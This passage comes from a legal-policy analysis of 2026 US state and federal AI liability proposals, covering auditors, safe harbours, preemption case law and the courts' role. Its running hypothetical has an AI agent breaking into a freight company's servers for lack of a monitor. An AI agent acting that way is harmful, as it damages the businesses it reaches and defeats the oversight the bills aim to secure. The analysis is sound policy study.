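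A legislature that wanted a safe harbour could limit most of the harm. It could require a test that careless developers fail, restrict the protection to risks the test covers, and exclude dangers the developer knew about. It could also follow Connecticut and protect developers only from punitive damages, so that injured people could still recover full compensation.

### Independent verification organisations

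Someone has to check whether a developer followed a standard, and the AI governance group Fathom would give this job to independent verification organisations. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom argues that these organisations could adjust their checks as the technology changes, and compares them to the private board that writes American accounting rules. Fathom has a direct interest in the idea, since it sponsored SB 813 and described itself as one of a handful of organisations likely to qualify under the original version.

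California's legislators removed most of the legal protection before they passed the bill. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the legislature's own analyses show the main steps:

- In March 2025, certification was an affirmative defence for anyone facing a claim over the certified system.
- After a hearing in April 2025, it became a rebuttable presumption for developers only.
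- By January 2026, the presumption had gone, and the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards instead.
- In August 2026, legislators removed the commission and its plan for two levels of safety standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation. A state agency must write the criteria for these organisations by 1 January 2028, and it must consider government agencies' existing standards, which could include NIST's. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

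This is the evidence-only design, and it probably changes little, because most courts would let a jury hear about a relevant audit anyway. Oddly, the law makes the fact of the audit relevant but does not mention the result, so a developer could cite an audit that found serious faults. It also defines an audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a developer might pass without anyone testing whether its agent breaks into servers. The freight company's lawyers should therefore ask to see the whole report.

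The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, thinks even this goes too far. Its *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) objects that AI auditing is too immature for the state to endorse particular auditors, and that the bill sets no minimum level of experience for them. It also points out that the bill doesn't say who decides which standards count as "identified", although those standards matter in court. That last criticism is fair, and the agency could answer it by publishing a list of those standards.

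The alliance also worries that every company will feel it has to buy voluntary audits. That could happen, as with any precaution that becomes common, but a jury can still decide that a particular company didn't need one. The industry is divided on this. OpenAI is a member of the alliance, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the company supported SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out these audits.

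A more serious weakness is that developers will choose and pay the organisations that check them. The Senate committee warned that organisations competing for customers might lower their standards in a "race to the bottom". SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but an organisation that gives a developer a failing result may still lose that developer's future business.

Ohio's House Bill 628 has a stronger remedy. The attorney general would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, though the attorney general could first let the organisation correct the problem. This may be too strict. If an organisation approves 100 systems and each has a 1% yearly chance of causing such a harm, its chance of facing revocation within a year is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Careful organisations might stay out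 of the business. A better test would compare the number of harmful incidents with the number predicted from the organisation's own results.

Fathom testified in favour of the Ohio bill at committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when the legislative session ends this month. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected it to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

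Illinois requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The auditors must follow accepted auditing standards and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But in a letter quoted in the same analysis, business groups call the present supply of AI auditors and standards "virtually non-existent".

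NIST could help most by giving verification organisations a common test. Under both SB 813 and the Ohio bill, each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods. One might test an agent on 20 easy servers and another on 200 difficult ones, and both could approve it. If every organisation also had to report its results on the same NIST test, a state could see which ones were approving agents that others would reject.

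## How would federal proposals divide the work between NIST and the courts?

States can reward developers for following NIST's guidance, but Congress can override the states. It could make the guidance compulsory, leave it voluntary, or stop injured people from suing developers that comply. Members of Congress, the White House and an AI company put forward plans in 2026. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

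The two most detailed plans come from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, and in July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Several of the other plans are only principles, outlines or reports of negotiations.

| Proposal | Work for NIST or its AI centre | Do the standards bind developers? | State tort claims | Latest known status |
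|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | The centre writes standards, tests models and licenses auditors | No, but the Commerce Secretary could issue binding rules | Expressly preserved, though auditors are largely immune | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | None by name | Yes, minimum rules from a new Commerce official | Probably preserved, but not expressly; auditors are largely immune | In two House committees |
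| Senate draft (September) | Undecided | A duty of care would | Unclear | Under negotiation, with no published text |
| White House accord (29 September) | Unclear | No | Unchanged | Signed by six companies |
| Cantwell framework (7 October) | NIST sets the standards | Apparently, with penalties undecided | Unclear | Principles without bill text |
| House draft on lawsuits (7 October) | Unclear | Unclear | Easier to bring | Draft |
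| Anthropic draft (16 October) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Under revision |
| Hazard-level framework (November) | NIST and other agencies set danger levels and safeguards | Yes | Unclear | Policy framework |

### What can preemption remove?

Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and Congress can also preempt all state regulation of a subject. Congress can limit preemption to the statutes and regulations that states have written for AI, such as California's SB 53. It can also preempt tort claims, because a court that makes a developer pay damages for leaving out a monitor is in effect requiring developers to install one. Preempting only the statutes and regulations would deprive the freight company of some useful disclosures, while preempting tort claims as well could defeat its whole case.

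Whether a federal law blocks state tort claims often depends on a few words in the statute. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker for not fitting a propeller guard after his wife fell from a boat and the propeller killed her. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. The Supreme Court read those words as covering statutes and regulations but not tort claims, and let the lawsuit continue.

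In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment. Federal law bars states from imposing any "requirement" on medical devices that differs from federal requirements, and the Supreme Court held that tort duties count as requirements. The patient therefore could not sue over a design that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

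A savings clause lists what a preemption clause leaves in place, but it doesn't always protect a lawsuit from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Under the federal statute, meeting a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked her claim, by five votes to four, because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and a verdict requiring airbags would have taken away that choice.

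NIST's voluntary guidance should not have this effect, because it is not law. But if the Commerce Department issued a regulation that let developers choose among three NIST methods for stopping an agent, a developer sued for choosing the slowest could rely on *Geier*. The department could reduce this risk by stating in the regulation that offering the choice is not meant to limit lawsuits.

### The same standard as a minimum and as a complete defence

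Suppose Congress mandates a NIST standard that requires developers to be able to stop an agent within 30 seconds. One developer's agent works in a bank's payment system and does $10,000 of harm per second when it goes wrong. There are ten genuine alarms a year. The developer chooses a 30-second design, although a network cut-off that stops the agent in 2 seconds would cost $0.9 million more and avert $2.8 million of harm a year.

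In one bill, Congress preserves common-law claims, as it did for boats, so the 30-second limit is a minimum standard. Even though the developer has met it, a jury can still find that a careful company would have bought the cut-off.

In another bill, Congress forbids states to impose any requirement "different from or in addition to" the federal one, and defines requirements to include tort duties. Meeting the 30-second limit is then a complete defence, so the developer wins and has no financial reason to buy a device that would save the public a net $1.9 million a year. In both cases, a developer that takes 40 seconds has broken the federal rule and can probably still be sued.

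In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court gave the best argument for a complete defence, which is that a regulator can consider everyone who benefits from a product, while a jury sees only the person the product injured. Developers would also have one national rule to follow instead of 50 sets of verdicts.

The strength of this argument depends on how thorough the regulator's review is. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each application for the kind of approval in *Riegel*. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the agency cleared by a quicker route, which took about 20 hours on average. If a developer declares that it meets a NIST standard, a regulator may not have reviewed its product at all. A complete defence is hard to justify unless someone reviews each model about as closely as the FDA reviews a new heart device.

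Neither House text gives developers this defence, but both give auditors something close to it.

### The Great American AI Act would make the centre a regulator of auditors

The June draft would write NIST's AI centre into law under its 2025 name. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, about nine times what NIST counted for it in 2026. The centre would develop voluntary security standards with NIST's laboratories and evaluate American and foreign models. It would also catalogue existing test methods and check whether they work, which could be especially useful to courts.

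The centre would also license the independent verification organisations that large developers would have to hire. It would set their qualifications, review their reports and revoke licences. The centre's standards would remain voluntary for developers, but the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the centre's director, could make binding rules on thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore make a voluntary NIST test legally mandatory without new legislation.

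The draft bars states from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which closely resembles the wording in the boat case. It also preserves every remedy under state common law, and the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office confirms that this is intentional. The freight company could still sue for negligence and use the centre's standards as evidence.

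One section of the draft makes licensed auditors immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The draft's protection for common-law claims does not limit this immunity, because it applies only to the section on state laws. The only exception to the immunity is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the centre's rules, guidelines and recommendations cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct as a matter of law.

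If the centre recommended a test that turned out to be too easy, and an agent that passed it caused a catastrophe, the test would be ordinary evidence in a lawsuit against the developer but a complete defence in one against the auditor. Auditors would be treated differently because one that earns $5 million from an assessment can't pay for a $10 billion loss, and few firms might offer audits if they had to. But the immunity removes much of an auditor's financial reason to do more than the centre recommends. Congress could instead limit an auditor's liability to, say, ten times its fee, so that it would still risk losing money.

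The immunity would probably not stop the freight company from suing an auditor. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, and the freight company lost $4 million.

The draft would also keep secret whatever a developer gives the centre, unless the developer agrees to publication, and would bar any government from using the information to regulate the activity it concerns. These protections should encourage developers to share more, but they would put into law the secrecy that already keeps most of the centre's results from injured people. The draft does not appear to stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its own copy.

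Supporters of a single national standard say it would help innovation and reduce differences between states, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The White House took a similar position in March. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wanted states to keep their general laws, including those against fraud, but not to regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

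Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry and labour groups as well.

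The American Action Forum also asks where development ends and deployment begins. The draft counts a developer's evaluation before release as development, so a state could not require the developer to test whether its agent breaks into servers. But a state could probably require a monitor while customers use the agent, because the draft preserves laws on activities after deployment. The state could not make the developer test that monitor before release. The draft's preemption, the centre's new legal basis and the audit requirement would all last three years.

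### What did the FRONTIER Act change?

The July bill would move the central role from NIST, which it does not mention, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and write the rules for licensing auditors. Developers would have to explain how they use widely accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which could include NIST's.

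The bill would require two kinds of audit. A large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their framework and safeguards were adequate.

Developers would have to publish both kinds of report within 30 days, with sensitive passages removed. This would help plaintiffs much more than the June draft, under which audit reports would go to the centre and be exempt from freedom of information requests. Developers would also have to keep the full reports for at least five years, so they should still exist when a lawsuit begins.

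The licensed organisations would apply a weaker test than negligence. They would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings $5 billion of benefits a year and carries a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its benefits exceed its expected loss of $1 billion a year.

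Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would avert an expected $500 million of harm a year, so leaving it out is clearly negligent under Hand's formula. The model would still pass the bill's test without the safeguard, because the test is whether the world is better off with the model than without it. Under negligence law, each precaution is judged by whether it was worth its cost. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might include the safeguard, but if they didn't, the threat of a lawsuit would be the main legal reason to buy it, which is a strong argument for keeping tort claims alongside the bill.

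The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's. It is limited to disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk, and it has no expiry date. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the preemption is aimed at state laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

But the text bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers in these areas. The patient in *Riegel* lost because of the word "requirement," and the text also drops the June draft's sentence preserving common-law remedies. A developer could argue that a verdict against it is a new requirement.

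The freight company's claim would probably survive preemption, for two reasons. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. The claim also concerns a missing monitor, which is not one of the preempted subjects. A claim that the developer should have warned the public about its test results would be more likely to be preempted, because the preempted subjects include the disclosure of tests related to catastrophic risk.

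Congress could remove most of the doubt by restoring the June sentence. Another Senate bill from 2026 expressly preserves "a body of common law", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. ARI would go further by providing that compliance with a federal scheme creates no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability. That would prevent a defence based on compliance alone, but a court should still let the jury hear that a developer complied.

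As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

### A federal duty of care

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report and adds that the draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests.

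A duty of care can cover dangers nobody has written a rule for, which is its main advantage over a list of required safeguards. But like negligence law, it doesn't specify how much prevention is enough. A duty to have a "goal" could even be weaker than negligence, since a developer might sincerely aim to prevent a catastrophe but do it badly. Courts and officials could use a NIST test to judge the design rather than the developer's intention.

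The reported terms do not settle whether injured people could sue for a breach. If they couldn't, a victim might still argue that breaching the federal duty was negligence in itself. That argument would help the victims of a catastrophe but not the freight company, because Congress would have created the duty to prevent a different and much larger kind of harm than the company's.

### Should NIST write binding standards?

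Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would give NIST the largest role. Under her framework of 7 October, NIST would set standards for advanced models, including ways to deal with loss of control. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that penalties are undecided and could be civil or criminal. Cantwell earlier co-sponsored a bill, S. 3952, that would write the centre into law but keep its testing standards voluntary.

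*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), released in November, has a similar aim. It would give NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. These levels would be modeled on the government's existing scales for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The framework argues that without common standards, courts face greater uncertainty about liability. It also warns that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies even from responsibility for risks they should have anticipated.

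Binding standards would apply to developers that ignore voluntary ones, and a jury could use a required safeguard as a clear minimum. But developers may be less willing to let NIST test their unreleased models if the result could lead to a penalty. NIST would also face much more pressure over the wording of its standards.

Congress could reduce both problems by letting NIST write the standards and another body enforce them. Some computer security standards already work this way. NIST develops them, the Commerce Secretary approves them, and federal agencies must follow them. For AI, a separate regulator could make a NIST test compulsory while NIST continued its confidential work with developers.

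A House draft, also from 7 October, would make it easier to sue AI developers, which would help people like the owners of the freight company, who may have a good case but can't afford to prove it. Opponents can reply that, while the standard of care is so uncertain, more lawsuits will also lead developers to buy more precautions just to impress juries. That objection supports publishing a test method alongside such a law rather than keeping lawsuits difficult.

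On 19 November, three more House members released an outline of a bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's effect on lawsuits will depend on its final wording, as the two texts by Obernolte and Trahan show.

### Who should decide first whether to block a model?

The FRONTIER Act and a draft by Anthropic divide the work between officials and judges differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect at once. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. If the Secretary had already published test methods relevant to the danger, the department would have to apply them before making a longer order, even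 if no developer had to use them.

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The government would first have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and evaluators would not need a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

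In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The argument for making officials go to court first is that a judge can stop them from blocking a model for political reasons or on poor evidence.

Whether the Secretary should act before a court rules depends on how often officials would be right. Suppose a dangerous model causes $50 million of expected harm a day and a court needs ten days to decide, so waiting for the court costs $500 million. Suppose also that wrongly suspending a safe model costs $20 million a day for 45 days, or $900 million. If the court always reaches the right answer, letting the Secretary act first is better only if the model has more than a 64% chance of being dangerous. A reliable test would help under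 either system, because it would make officials less likely to suspend a safe model and could help a court decide sooner.

### Could breaking the White House accord matter in court?

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that relies on internal controls and independent audits. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Supporters can point out that companies can start work on a pledge immediately, while Congress is still debating, and adjust it as the technology changes. Critics can reply that a company may drop the most expensive promises when a competitor gets ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a large developer that failed to follow its own published framework could owe up to $1 million a day.

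The accord's value depends heavily on who decides what counts as an adequate audit. If a company promises to test its agent on ten easy servers, an auditor could confirm that it ran the test and give it a good report. A better auditor would also check whether ten easy servers were enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both checks, at least for the largest developers. If the accord leaves the choice to the companies and the auditors they pay, they will have a reason to check only that the test was run.

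NIST would be a better choice to define the audit. It could combine its draft guide to benchmarks and its October practices into a minimum audit that includes some tests the developer hasn't seen. The auditor would also have to state what it was not allowed to examine.

The accord is not a statute, so it can't preempt the freight company's claim, and breaking it is not negligence in itself. The company would struggle to sue for breach of contract because it is not a party to the accord. But if the developer had signed the pledge and then skipped the audits, the freight company could show the jury both the pledge and the failure to keep it, as with any other public promise. If the developer hadn't signed, the promises of six competitors would still be some evidence of custom, and stronger evidence if those competitors had kept them.

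If the consultants had chosen the agent because of the pledge, they might have their own claim for misleading advertising, although some state consumer protection laws exclude business customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could also act against a company that advertised audits it never had.

All of these claims are easier to prove if the company promised something specific, such as having an outside auditor run a particular NIST test before each release, because it either did that or didn't. A company that promised only "internal controls" can point the jury to almost any control it had.
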